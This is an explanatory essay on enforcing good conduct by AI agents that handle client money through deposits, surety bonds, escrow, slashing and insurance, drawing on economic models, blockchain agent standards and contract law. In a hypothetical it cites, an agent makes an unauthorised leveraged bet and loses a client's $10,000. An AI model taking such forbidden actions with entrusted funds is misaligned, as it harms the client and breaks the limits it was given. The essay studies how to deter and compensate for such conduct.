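# Collateral, bonds and slashing as enforcement against AI agents that can be copied

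## What a forfeitable stake does and why copying matters

A stake is an asset that a party sets aside in advance and loses if it breaks the terms of a deal. Landlords' security deposits and contractors' performance bonds work this way. Since 2025 developers have proposed stakes for AI agents, which are language-model programs that can hold money, place orders and hire other programs with little human supervision. Deposits and bonds were developed for counterparties that cannot be copied, whereas whoever runs an AI agent can easily copy, delete and restart it.

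A shop owner wants to buy $10,000 worth of espresso machines from an overseas wholesaler. Online she finds an AI agent that will choose a seller, negotiate and place the order for a $200 fee. She has never met the operator, meaning the person or firm that deploys the agent and controls its accounts. To reassure her, the operator has deposited a $3,000 stake with a third party, and she sends the agent the $10,000. If the machines arrive, the operator earns the fee and gets the stake back. If the agent instead sends her money to the operator's wallet or buys scrap, it has committed a breach, meaning conduct that breaks the terms on which the operator posted the stake. Once someone establishes the breach, the operator loses all or part of the stake, and this loss is called forfeiture.

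### Compensation, deterrence and screening

The $3,000 deposit in this deal can compensate the shop owner, deter the operator, or keep bad operators out of the market, but it works much better for some of these purposes than for others.

The deposit is too small to compensate her fully. If her $10,000 vanishes and the third party pays her the whole $3,000 deposit, she is still $7,000 down. The deposit also fails to deter theft, because an operator who takes $10,000 and forfeits $3,000 comes out $7,000 ahead.

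Screening happens before any money moves, and here the small deposit does rather well. Suppose that one operator's agent botches a third of its orders, that another's botches one in a hundred, and that each botched order costs the full deposit. The careless operator expects to lose $1,000 a deal against a fee of $200 and stays away. The careful one expects to lose $30 and takes the work. The shop owner could not have told the two agents apart by looking at them. (The deposit also sorts by wealth, since a careful operator without $3,000 to spare stays away too.)

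A bigger stake does not automatically do all three jobs either. If the deposit rises to $10,000 but only half of all thefts end in forfeiture, a victim who proves her case gets everything back, but the operator expects to lose only $5,000 for a gain of $10,000, so theft still pays. If a backer puts up the $10,000 and cannot recover it from the operator, the shop owner is protected but the operator has nothing at risk. If the forfeited money is destroyed or goes to the platform, the operator bears the full loss but the victim receives nothing.

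Developers have drawn part of this distinction. In *ERC-8183*, an Ethereum Magicians forum thread about a draft escrow standard, one contributor gave reasons why the parties who judge an agent's work should post a stake. A minimum stake screens judges by making throwaway identities expensive. Slashing, the automatic forfeiture of a deposit under a protocol's rules, deters corruption if a corrupt judge would lose more than they gain. The remaining reason concerned collusion, and the contributor did not mention compensating a client harmed by a bad judgment.

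Stakes also burden honest agents, because money held as a deposit can't be used for anything else. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents an economic model of agents that earn a reputation and may then exploit it by cheating. In the model, a larger stake reduces the temptation to cheat but raises the cost of operating honestly, and it can change how much effort an honest agent puts into its work.

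### Why ordinary sanctions lose force against software

Most strangers who trade with each other post no deposit and rely instead on courts, licences and reputation. A human buyer who ran off with the $10,000 would risk a criminal record, a lawsuit and the loss of a career, which usually far outweigh the gain.

No court can imprison an agent, and deleting it does little to an operator who has kept the files. The operator can still go to prison or pay damages if someone can identify them, which is usually possible in ordinary finance. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that software can't become a counterparty there without account opening, customer identity checks and an agreed allocation of liability. But on public blockchains, a program that controls an address can use financial protocols directly, with no account in any human's name.

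That leaves reputation, which attaches to an identity. Gatta and colleagues treat a good record as capital, since it brings in future business. At each point, the agent's controller can either keep earning from the record or take the money clients have entrusted to the agent, abandon the name and return under a new one. This identity reset has two costs in the model: the future income the old record would have earned and the direct expense of getting back into business. If a new name is cheap and trust builds quickly, both costs are small, and reputation alone may not deter the controller from taking the money.

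An agent that takes a new name has to win customers again, even if registering the name costs nothing. An agent with a long and profitable history therefore has something to protect. It can also steal the most, because in this model a better record brings more money under the agent's control.

A stake avoids some of these difficulties. The third party holding the $3,000 can withhold it without knowing the operator's name or address. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, three scholars of law and philosophy, base a broader proposal on the same point in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*. They argue that an agent needs resources such as computing power and capital whatever its goals, so a legal system that can confiscate those resources has leverage over the agent. They would place the resources in registered companies that AI agents run and humans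 own, with the owners' names disclosed. An anonymous stake also provides assets that can be confiscated, but it doesn't disclose the owner, so the deposit may be all that anyone can ever collect.

### What copying changes

Copies are running agents that start from the same model and the same instructions or memory. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note that copying is instant, a single task may involve dozens of coordinating copies, and some agents exist for only seconds. Copying affects a stake in three ways.

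An operator can discard an agent after a breach and restart it under another name. The restarted agent has all the old one's abilities, and a ban or bad rating on the old name does not apply to it. The operator still loses the forfeited deposit, but once it is gone, the operator has no further penalty to fear.

One stake can also cover many copies acting at once. The exposure is the total that all the agents covered by the stake could gain by breaching at a given moment. If the $3,000 covers fifty copies, and fifty shop owners each send $10,000 on the same afternoon, the exposure is $500,000. Each shop owner sees a $3,000 deposit and may be unable to see the other forty-nine customers.

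Copies share the same flaws. A fake wholesaler whose website fools one copy will probably fool the others, because they run the same model with the same instructions. Unlike fifty human buyers, who would make different mistakes on different days, fifty copies can all make the same mistake within minutes.

### The agent-commerce standards of 2025 and 2026

The shop owner's deal needs a way to pay, a way to find and judge an agent, and a way to hold money until the work is done. Three technical standards now offer these separately, but none by itself ties an agent to a verified person.

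x402 covers payment. It revives a dormant web status code, 402, whose meaning is "Payment Required". An agent asks a website for data or a service, receives a reply with the price, and signs a payment authorisation. A go-between called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. The money is usually USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. The facilitator passes it to the seller and never returns it, so x402 gives a buyer no hold over a seller who fails to deliver.

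The x402 protocol dates from May 2025 and has strong institutional support. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on July 14 that Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company, had transferred x402 to a new x402 Foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services. PayPal joined on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* (2026).

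Actual use is harder to judge. In July, x402's own website claimed 75.41 million transactions worth $24.24 million over 30 days, according to Cryptoast's *La fondation Linux mise sur x402 pour les paiements des agents IA*. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments made between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026 on Base, a blockchain that carries much of the protocol's traffic. The payments totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. By count, 21.2% were fictitious, meaning that wallets paid themselves or money circled inside a closed group, and a further 63.8% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that some payments within clusters may be a legitimate wallet provider's bookkeeping. They estimate that independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million, a range that can't be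 narrowed from the ledger because it doesn't record who controls a payment.

Their study also shows how one operator can appear to be many. The operator lnpay ran 337 wallets, each seeded with 40 or 50 USDC, which sent 31.6 million payments to a single hub, and the hub returned 98% of its receipts to the original funder. Across all of Base, the 112 busiest wallets made more than half of all payments. When Ling and colleagues grouped wallets by operator, just three operators accounted for more than half. There is no evidence that a separate AI agent controlled each wallet, but a staking scheme that counted addresses would have the same difficulty telling one operator from many.

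*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a standard for finding and judging agents, proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain and compatible chains. It defines three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number that leads to a description of its services, the reputation registry collects clients' feedback, and the validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work, for example by parties who post a stake and run the job again. Only validation involves stakes, and the standard leaves the rules for slashing to other protocols. The revised text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, makes each identity a token that its owner can transfer, so an agent's good record can pass to a new and unknown controller.

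ERC-8004's identity and reputation registries have been live on Ethereum since January 29, 2026, although *AgentValve* (2026), an October paper on payment security, still describes the standard as proposed. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to May 13. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid description file and a declared service. One transaction created 182 identities. Some bulk registration is innocent, because platforms register identities and pass them on to users, but a replacement name can evidently cost very little.

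Feedback was also cheap to fake. A single false review was enough to raise the typical agent's score above 90 out of 100, at a median cost of $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry running on any of the three main networks, so the part of ERC-8004 that allows for stakes did not yet exist in practice. A companion standard, *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), defines verification for a registered agent's tokens, media content, code, web applications and wallets, but not for the operator's legal identity.

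*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed standard for escrow, in which a third party or a program holds money until agreed conditions decide who receives it. It was proposed in February and was still a draft in late November. The client locks the price of a job in a program on the blockchain, and the agent submits its work. An evaluator, whom the client names at the start and who may be the client, then pays the agent or returns the money to the client. This decision can't be appealed. If the deadline passes without a decision, the client can reclaim the money. The standard mentions identity checks only as an example of an optional add-on, and the agent's side posts no deposit. It does suggest staking for high-value jobs, but as protection against a dishonest evaluator.

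Escrow protects the $200 fee for buying the espresso machines, but not the $10,000 purchase money, which the agent needs in hand to buy them. Crapis and colleagues sketch an extension for a similar case, in which an agent exchanges one digital token for another on a client's behalf. The client's capital goes straight to the agent when the job starts, and the agent must deposit what it has bought before it can submit its work. If it never submits, the client recovers her fee after the deadline, but the agent keeps the capital. Another contributor to the *ERC-8183* forum thread has proposed a remedy called AgentBond, which would add bonds to these jobs and let two out of three reviewers settle a dispute. Its contracts were running on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no monetary value.

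## How large a stake must be to deter a breach

In the shop owner's deal, a $3,000 deposit didn't deter theft, and even $10,000 could be too little. The stake needed to deter a breach depends on what the operator gains from the breach, how often breaches lead to forfeiture, and what else the operator loses.

### The deterrence condition

Let S be the stake and G the extra money a breach earns compared with honest performance. Let p be the forfeiture probability, the chance that someone detects the breach, proves it and takes the stake. Let R be the future profit the operator loses with the agent's identity, because clients stop hiring an agent known to steal.

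A breach brings in G for certain and costs S + R with probability p. The operator has no financial reason to breach when

p(S + R) ≥ G, or equivalently S ≥ G/p − R.

Suppose a breach yields $1,000 and one breach in four ends in forfeiture. If the identity is worth nothing, the stake must be at least $4,000. If the identity would have earned another $1,500, a stake of $2,500 is enough.

| Forfeiture probability | Stake needed if R = $0 | Stake needed if R = $1,500 |
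|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | none |
| 50% | $2,000 | $500 |
| 25% | $4,000 | $2,500 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $8,500 |

Each dollar of future profit reduces the required stake by a dollar in every row, until no stake is needed. Better detection can reduce it by much more. Raising p from 10% to 25% cuts the stake by $6,000, four times the reduction from the identity worth $1,500.

The condition assumes that the operator keeps the gain from a breach even when caught. If the victim recovers the $1,000 whenever she proves the breach, the operator profits only three times in four, and with R at zero a $3,000 stake is enough. The condition also assumes that the operator weighs only money. Conscience, fear of prison or a dislike of risk would each lower the stake needed. It further assumes that losing the stake and losing the business are equally likely. Clients may drop an agent on a suspicion too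 weak to justify forfeiture, in which case R deters more than the formula suggests.

### Future profit as a hostage

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how a government could stop its law enforcers from taking bribes. One remedy was to monitor the enforcers and pay them enough to make honesty worth more than the bribes, which corresponds to increasing R. Another was to make them post bonds, which corresponds to increasing S.

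Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when R is enough by itself. They imagined a market in which no court enforces contracts, but every customer learns at once if a firm sells shoddy goods. At the ordinary competitive price, the threat of losing all future customers doesn't keep firms honest, because a firm that only covers its costs loses nothing when its customers leave.

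Customers therefore have to pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". At an interest rate of 5% per period, a premium of $50 a period has a present value of $1,000, so losing it would roughly cancel a one-time gain of that size. Competing firms then spend the premium on investments such as signs, logos and advertising, which become worthless if customers leave. Klein and Leffler call the value of these investments an "explicit hostage" and liken it to collateral.

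Several of Klein and Leffler's conditions are hard to meet for AI agents. There has to be a premium, and an agent competing with many near-identical agents may earn little above its costs. A cheating firm also must not be able to increase its sales too sharply, because it collects the premium on every shoddy unit. At 5% interest, the increase has to stay below 20 times normal output. Klein and Leffler thought this was reasonable to assume for ordinary producers, but it is a less safe assumption for software that an operator can copy.

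A premium also deters cheating only if the business has no known end date. If everyone knows which sale will be the firm's last, no premium can deter cheating on that sale, because there are no later sales to lose. Customers then distrust the last sale, which makes the sale before it effectively the last, and so on back to the start. A stake works better because an operator can still lose it after the agent's last job, provided the holder keeps it until any breach would have been discovered.

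In a footnote, Klein and Leffler also assume that a firm that has lost its customers can't return to the industry under a new name. Without that assumption, R is only the cost of switching to a new identity. If an agent makes $50 a day and would need 30 days to win back its business under a new name, earning nothing in the meantime, R is $1,500. If it would need only one day, R falls to $50 plus the registration cost, and the stake in the earlier example rises from $2,500 to about $3,950.

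### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

R doesn't fall to zero if clients are wary of newcomers. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed that this wariness is hard to avoid and that it disadvantages honest newcomers.

In the model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a fixed share of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can look up the past actions taken under each name.

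Cooperation is easy to maintain when names are permanent, because players can cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. But if new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer and other players will cooperate again. Players could all threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one accident would end cooperation for everyone.

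A convention of paying dues is more robust. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them just often enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting again as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does appreciably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. If a share α of players leaves each round, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α) points per round, compared with 1 under full cooperation. The loss is about 5% when a tenth of the players leave each round and 14% when a quarter do.

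Genuine newcomers pay these dues too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. The same would apply to new AI agents. If clients readily trust new agents, R is small and an operator loses little by cheating. Clients can raise R by making new agents work for low fees or accept worse terms, but honest operators then face the same conditions.

An entry fee for each new name can replace the dues. Friedman and Resnick point out that the fee itself wastes nothing, since it only moves money from one person to another, but it can shut out poorer players. In one of their examples, players expect to stay for ten rounds, and a unit of money is worth 1 point to a poor player but 0.01 points to a rich one. A rich player gains 1 point by cheating once, so the fee has to be about 100 units to deter cheating. A poor player would never pay that, because the fee is worth 100 points to them and they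 expect to earn only 10 by playing.

Friedman and Resnick mention a forfeitable bond as an alternative to a fee. An honest player gets the bond back and loses only the use of the money while it is locked up. But a poor player still has to find the 100 units, and somebody has to decide who has misbehaved. A fee doesn't require that decision, because everyone who takes a new name pays it.

Their preferred solution is to make names scarce. A certifier checks each person's identity and issues one pseudonym per person for each marketplace. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the certifier sign the pseudonym without seeing it. A player who ruins a certified name can't get a second one, so the full value of the name is at risk even though nobody knows who owns it. For AI agents, the certificate would have to go to the operator, since an operator can create as many agents as it likes.

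### How reputation can increase the temptation to cheat

Gatta and colleagues model identity resets and stakes together. An agent's record consists of its reputation level, which is how well clients rate it, and its maturity, which is how much evidence supports that rating. Both range from 0 to 1, and together they determine volume, the money clients entrust to the agent each period. In the numerical examples, volume as a share of its maximum is the square root of the product of level and maturity. If the maximum is $10,000 a period, an agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 attracts $3,000, while one that scores 0.9 on both attracts $9,000.

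In each period the agent's controller chooses between honest work and a one-shot deviation, meaning a theft followed by an identity reset.

- Honest work earns a fee of 6% of volume. The controller also chooses how much effort to make, and more effort costs more but improves the rating. The agent must keep a stake equal to a fixed fraction of its volume, called the stake ratio. Locking up this money has a carrying cost.
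- Cheating brings in 70% of volume. The controller forfeits the stake, pays a re-entry cost of $500 and starts again with a level and maturity of 0.01, which attract only $100 a period.

Forfeiture follows every deviation in this model, so p is 1.

Over a single period, an agent with a perfect record, a stake of S and a carrying cost of 2% of the stake earns $7,000 − $500 − S by cheating and $600 − 0.02S by working honestly. The two are equal when S is $5,900 divided by 0.98, or about $6,020, so the threshold is a stake of about 60% of volume. The true figure is somewhat higher because this comparison omits the cost of the effort that honest work requires.

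The stake needed to deter theft is also much higher if some thefts go unpunished. The same calculation gives about $12,290 if half of thefts end in forfeiture and about $25,650 if a quarter do.

Future income lowers the stake needed. Gatta and colleagues solve the model exactly for the limiting case in which reputation never changes, so a restarted agent remains a newcomer forever. In their example, each period's income is worth 90% as much as the previous period's, and the carrying cost is 3%. A controller with a perfect record gains $6,400 by stealing $7,000 instead of earning a $600 fee, but loses about $5,850 in future fees and re-entry costs. A stake of about $790 removes the remaining gain of about $550, after allowing for the carrying cost.

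So the required stake falls from about 60% of volume to 8%, but only because the restarted agent never recovers. If a new name could win back the full $10,000 by the next period, the controller would face the same future whether or not it cheated, and the required stake would return to about 60%. Real markets fall somewhere between these cases, depending on how quickly clients trust a new name. Xiong and colleagues found that a false review can cost less than a cent, which suggests that a good rating, at least, need not take long to acquire.

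In the same example, a better reputation can make cheating more tempting because it brings more volume. Each extra dollar of volume adds 70 cents to what the controller can steal today. It also adds 6 cents a period in honest fees, but those are worth only 60 cents in total after discounting. The gain from theft therefore grows faster than the value of staying honest. With no stake, the $500 re-entry cost deters cheating only while an agent handles less than about $4,460 a period.

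This depends heavily on how much the controller values future income. If next period's income is worth 95% of today's, 6 cents a period is worth $1.20, and a better reputation makes the agent more honest. The re-entry cost matters just as much. If re-entry were free in the 90% example, cheating would be profitable at every volume unless the agent posted a stake.

Gatta and colleagues also calculate the share of all combinations of level and maturity at which cheating is profitable. This share generally falls as the stake ratio rises or as the controller gives more weight to the future. In the 90% example, their formula for slow-moving reputations implies that cheating is profitable in about 48% of combinations with no stake and in none with a stake of 10% of volume. These are shares of possible combinations, and real agents may be concentrated in one part of the range. In a market of mostly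 newcomers, few agents would be tempted to cheat, but the busiest agents could still hold most of the money.

The share is generally larger if an agent that steals once can keep its account with a lower rating, because its controller keeps the long track record and so loses less than by starting again. A marketplace that allows this may therefore need larger stakes than one that removes the agent's account, even if new accounts are easy to open.

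### What large stakes cost honest agents

The main objection to large stakes is that honest agents have to pay for them. In the shop owner's deal, the operator could earn $200 or steal $10,000. If re-entry is free and the stake costs 2% to carry, the single-period calculation gives a stake of $10,000. Carrying it costs $200, which is the entire fee, so an honest operator earns nothing.

The carrying cost depends on how long the money stays locked up. If capital costs 10% a year, a carrying cost of 2% corresponds to a lockup of about ten weeks, which is plausible for a shipment of espresso machines from overseas. For a job that takes an hour, the carrying cost is almost zero, provided that a breach would be detected just as fast.

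Poor detection makes the problem worse because it requires a larger stake. In the single-period example where a quarter of thefts lead to forfeiture, the $25,650 stake costs $513 to carry at 2%, out of a $600 fee. At 3%, the required stake rises to about $26,800 and costs about $805 to carry, so an honest agent would lose money and is deterred from taking the work too.

Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat. An agent that cheats loses its stake once, while an honest agent pays to carry it every period. If carrying a dollar of stake costs a per period, and a dollar received next period is worth β today, an honest agent pays a/(1 − β) over its lifetime for each dollar of stake. When a is greater than 1 − β, this is more than a dollar, so carrying the stake costs more than losing it. In the slow-reputation case, raising the stake then makes cheating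 relatively more attractive for any agent that handles much more money than a newcomer.

For example, let β be 0.95, the carrying cost 7.5%, the fee 10% and the share that can be stolen 99%. An agent handling $10,000 a period has honest fees worth $20,000 over its lifetime and could steal $9,900. A $1,000 stake lowers the value of honest work by $1,500, to $18,500, and the proceeds of theft by $1,000, to $8,900. The stake therefore shrinks the advantage of honesty by about $500, though honest work is still worth more than twice as much as theft.

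The example reflects a general result for the slow-reputation case. Raising the stake never makes cheating pay at a record where it didn't pay before, even where it increases the temptation. This result assumes that a, the carrying cost rate, is smaller than the fee rate. Since the stake in the model is always smaller than the volume, carrying it then never uses up the whole fee. The shop owner's deal breaks this assumption, because the fee and the carrying cost are both 2%. Gatta and colleagues leave such cases to future research and suggest that excessive stakes could lead to more cheating in them.

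A larger stake can also reduce the quality of honest work, because it makes each extra dollar of business less profitable and so gives the agent less reason to work hard for a better rating. Gatta and colleagues derive this effect for agents that are always honest, and conclude that a marketplace should set the lowest stake that still deters cheating.

Marketplaces can ease the burden of a stake without reducing its size by paying interest on it. Gatta and colleagues also suggest accepting assets that have few other uses, since dollar-pegged tokens could earn a return through lending if they weren't staked. But while an asset that its owner can hardly use or sell costs little to lock up, the threat of losing it may also do little to deter a breach.

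None of this helps an honest operator who doesn't have the money, unless a third party supplies the stake for a price.

### Limits that rise with an agent's record

A marketplace could also admit poorer newcomers by limiting how much each agent can spend, and therefore steal, and raising the limit as the agent's record grows. The deterrence condition sets the limit at p(S + R), the most an agent should be able to gain from a breach. If p is 25%, a newcomer with a $400 stake and no reputation can safely handle $100. Once its record is worth $1,500 in future profit, the same stake supports a limit of $475.

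In Gatta and colleagues' slow-reputation example, re-entry is free. A newcomer who handles $100 and cheats can return as a newcomer, so it loses no reputation and needs the full single-period stake, about $66 at a carrying cost of 3%. An agent with a perfect record handling $10,000 needs about $1,480, or 15% of its volume. A marketplace could therefore require a higher percentage from newcomers and still ask them for very little money.

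An agent's limit must not rise faster than the value of its record. A higher limit brings in more future fees, which increases R, but it also increases G, the gain from theft, and in the 90% example G grows faster. The agent in that example has to add to its stake as its limit rises, however good its history.

Low limits also prevent honest trades. A capable new agent has to turn down a $5,000 order that it would have completed properly. Friedman and Resnick concluded that schemes in which newcomers start with small deals are less efficient than dues. Established players receive the dues, but nobody benefits when a newcomer turns down an order.

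The record also has to be expensive to fake. If a marketplace raises limits after a certain number of payments or good reviews, an operator can pay itself from its own wallets, as many x402 wallets appear to have done, and then steal up to the higher limit. The marketplace could instead count only the fees it has collected from the agent's jobs. Faking a record would then cost the operator money, which it would lose along with the name. An operator can still open many accounts and use the newcomer's limit on all of them at once, so each account needs its own stake.

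## Escrow, surety bonds and slashable deposits compared

A stake of the right size can still fail if the wrong person supplies it, holds it or receives it. Escrow, surety bonds and slashable deposits differ in whose money is at risk, who holds it, who decides whether there was a breach, and who gets the money afterwards.

### One failed job under three arrangements

*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a hypothetical client who tells an AI agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars. The agent misreads its instructions, makes an unauthorised leveraged bet and loses all the money. Suppose the client is the shop owner and the agent's fee is $200.

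If the fee was in escrow, she gets the $200 back but loses the $10,000, because the agent needed to hold that money itself. Escrow would have protected the $10,000 if it had been the price of a finished product, such as a piece of software.

A surety bond is a promise by a third party, the surety, to pay if the bonded party defaults. If the operator had bought a $10,000 bond, the shop owner would send her claim to the surety. The surety would investigate, pay her $10,000 and then demand the same amount from the operator.

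A slashable deposit is usually the operator's own money, held by a program on a blockchain. Once someone proves the breach, the program takes the $10,000, but the shop owner may not receive it. Some programs pay the victim, some pay a common treasury, and some burn the money, which means no one can ever use it again.

| | Escrow | Surety bond | Slashable deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose money is it? | The client's | The surety's at first, then the operator's | The operator's |
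| Who holds it? | A third party or a program | The surety, until it pays a claim | Usually a program |
| Who decides on breach? | An evaluator named in advance | The surety, or a court if there is a dispute | The protocol's rules, or a judge they appoint |
| Who receives it after a breach? | The client | The client | The client, a treasury or nobody |
| What does the shop owner recover? | $200 | $10,000 | Between nothing and $10,000 |

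### Surety bonds and insurance

Surety bonds are common in construction, where a performance bond protects the customer (the obligee) if the contractor (the principal) doesn't finish the building. Before issuing a bond, the surety underwrites the contractor, meaning that it assesses the risk and decides on what terms to accept it, based on the contractor's accounts, past projects and ability to do the job. It may also ask for collateral. The contractor pays a premium, typically a few percent of the bond's amount. If the contractor defaults, the surety can pay the customer or arrange for someone else to finish the work, up to the bond's limit.

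The surety then has a right to repayment from the contractor. It usually also has a signed indemnity agreement, often with the company's owners, so that they can't avoid the debt by letting the company fail.

An insurer normally can't recover what it pays out from its own customer, so its premiums have to cover the losses it expects. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of its jobs and each failure loses $10,000. An insurer has to charge at least $500 a job. A surety that expects to recover 90% of its payments from the operator needs to charge only $50 a job plus its costs, but the operator can expect to repay another $450 a job on average.

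This difference affects how careful the operator is. Suppose extra checks would cost $150 a job and reduce the failure rate from 5% to 1%. An operator who has to repay every loss would save an average of $400 a job in repayments, so the checks are worthwhile. An operator with full insurance at a fixed premium would save nothing and has no financial reason to run them.

Insurers can restore some of the incentive by charging less to operators who run the checks, if they can verify who does. They can also impose a deductible, the part of each loss that the operator bears. But with a $1,000 deductible, running the checks would save the operator only $40 a job. The deductible would have to be $3,750 for the savings to cover the cost of the checks.

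If the surety can't collect from the operator, it bears the loss as an insurer would, and its advantage disappears. A surety therefore needs to know who the operator is, whereas a program can hold a deposit from someone anonymous. The surety could demand full collateral instead, but then the operator would still have to put up the whole $10,000.

### Underwriters for AI agents

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard that combines escrow, collateral and an underwriter. The client's fee goes into escrow. If the agent also needs the client's capital, the operator asks an underwriter to cover it. The underwriter quotes a premium for the client to pay and may require collateral from the operator. If the client and operator both accept these terms, the agent can receive the capital. If the job then fails for a reason the policy covers, the operator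 may lose the collateral, and the underwriter reimburses the client up to an agreed limit. If either side refuses the terms, the client can cancel the job or go ahead at her own risk.

Their worked example is a $10 currency exchange with a 20-cent premium and $1 of collateral. In the same proportions, the shop owner would pay a $200 premium and the operator would post $1,000. After the failure, she would receive $10,000: $1,000 from the collateral and $9,000 from the underwriter. At that premium, the underwriter breaks even if one such job in 45 fails.

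The standard has no step for recovering the $9,000 from the operator, so it works more like insurance with a $1,000 deductible than like a surety bond. An operator who stole the $10,000 and forfeited the collateral would still gain $9,000.

Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with random values and random chances of failure averaging 15%. Clients bought cover if the premium was below their rough estimate of the expected loss. Operators agreed to post collateral 90% of the time when the amount was negligible and 10% of the time when it equalled the job's full value.

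When the underwriter knew the true risks and charged no markup, clients chose cover in 44.6% of jobs and their average losses fell by 61%. With premiums twice as high, only 12.6% chose cover and losses fell by 24%. In the run without a markup, the underwriter ended with a deficit of 1,412. Hua, Peng and colleagues conclude that a fair premium can't cover the most severe losses. But their formula gives the underwriter zero expected profit at that price, so the deficit in a single run may be bad luck.

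Underestimating risk did much more damage. An underwriter that missed every risk, and so charged no premium, lost 67,483. In the simulation, clients' losses fell by up to 91% when underwriters missed risks, but it counts clients as fully reimbursed even after the underwriter has run out of money.

The simulation also can't measure deterrence, because posting collateral never changes an operator's failure rate. Failures fell by 12% to 23% in the tests of different markups only because collateral demands stopped some jobs from going ahead. The standard covers only harms with a clear monetary value. Hua, Peng and colleagues leave hallucinations, biased output, defamation, privacy violations and psychological harm to future work because there is no agreed way to price them.

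*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes that an insurer post the slashable stake on the agent's behalf. The agent pays a premium and may post a deductible, which the insurer keeps if the agent misbehaves. The agent also lets the insurer inspect its private logs, so the insurer can assess risks and claims without making the logs public. If the insurer denies a claim, the client can appeal by posting a bond, which the insurer must match. A verifier then decides the dispute, and the loser forfeits its bond.

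Let L be the client's loss, B the bond, F the verifier's fee and G the agent's gain from misbehaving. Let S_I be the insurer's stake, S_A the agent's deductible and V the value of the agent's future business. Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to deviate from it, under three conditions:

- 2L + B > F, so that a client with a valid claim has reason to appeal.
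- S_I ≥ L, so that the insurer can pay the claim.
- S_A + V > G, so that the agent has no reason to misbehave.

The condition for appeals, L + B > F, is too weak because it counts the client's recovery twice. It treats a client who wins an appeal as recovering L, gaining B and paying F. The condition is easy to satisfy for a $10,000 loss, but may not be for a 32-cent payment.

If an agent can steal $10,000 and its future business is worth $1,500, the deductible has to exceed $8,500 to deter theft, however much the insurer has posted. This assumes that the verifier is always right. If only one theft in four led to forfeiture, the deductible would have to be at least $38,500. A surety's right of recovery would deter theft more strongly, because the operator would owe the rest of the loss as well as the deductible.

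Hu and Chen present a design and a proof, with no simulation or prototype. Their result excludes losses larger than the insurer's stake. They leave open how insurers should handle simultaneous failures among agents that share a model, or collusion between an insurer and an agent.

### The rule against penalties

If only one theft in four leads to forfeiture and the operator has no reputation to lose, deterring a $10,000 theft takes a $40,000 stake. But courts in common-law countries, including England and the United States, may refuse to enforce a sum that punishes a breach of contract.

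Parties to a contract can fix damages in advance under section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law that Trans-Lex reproduces. The amount must be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss, and an unreasonably large amount is an unenforceable penalty. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quoted the section's official comment that contract remedies exist to compensate, not to punish.

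Under the same section, a bond that is too large remains valid, but the client can't collect more than the loss. The shop owner could collect only $10,000 of a $40,000 bond. An operator with a one-in-four chance of losing $10,000 expects to lose $2,500, so the theft is profitable. The allowance for difficulties of proof doesn't obviously help, because it concerns the size of a loss, not the chance of catching a thief.

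In 1974 New York's highest court rejected the city of Rye's claim for the full $100,000 of a surety bond. As Casebriefs describes the facts, the city wouldn't let developers open six finished apartment buildings until they provided a bond for the timely completion of six more. The developers agreed to pay $200 for each day of delay and finished more than 500 days late. According to LexPlug's *City of Rye v. Public Service Mutual Insurance*, the city lost because it hadn't shown that either amount bore a reasonable relationship to its expected or actual loss. The court left room for penalties that a statute authorises, so a legislature could allow larger stakes for AI agents.

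English courts have more openly tolerated contract terms meant to deter breach since the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). Makdessi had agreed to sell a controlling stake in an advertising and marketing group. If he competed with the business, he would lose the remaining instalments of the price and the buyer could acquire his other shares cheaply. In a second case decided with it, a driver challenged an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The court upheld the terms in both cases.

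Judges used to ask whether a sum was a genuine estimate of the loss or an attempt to deter a breach. HSF Kramer's *Supreme Court rewrites English law rule on penalties* (2015) explains that the court rejected this test. Under the leading judgment, which Pinsent Masons quotes, the test is whether the burden on the party in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the contract performed. The car park's operator had legitimate interests in keeping spaces free for shoppers and in funding the scheme, according to Mondaq's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi*, and the £85 charge was no higher than those interests required.

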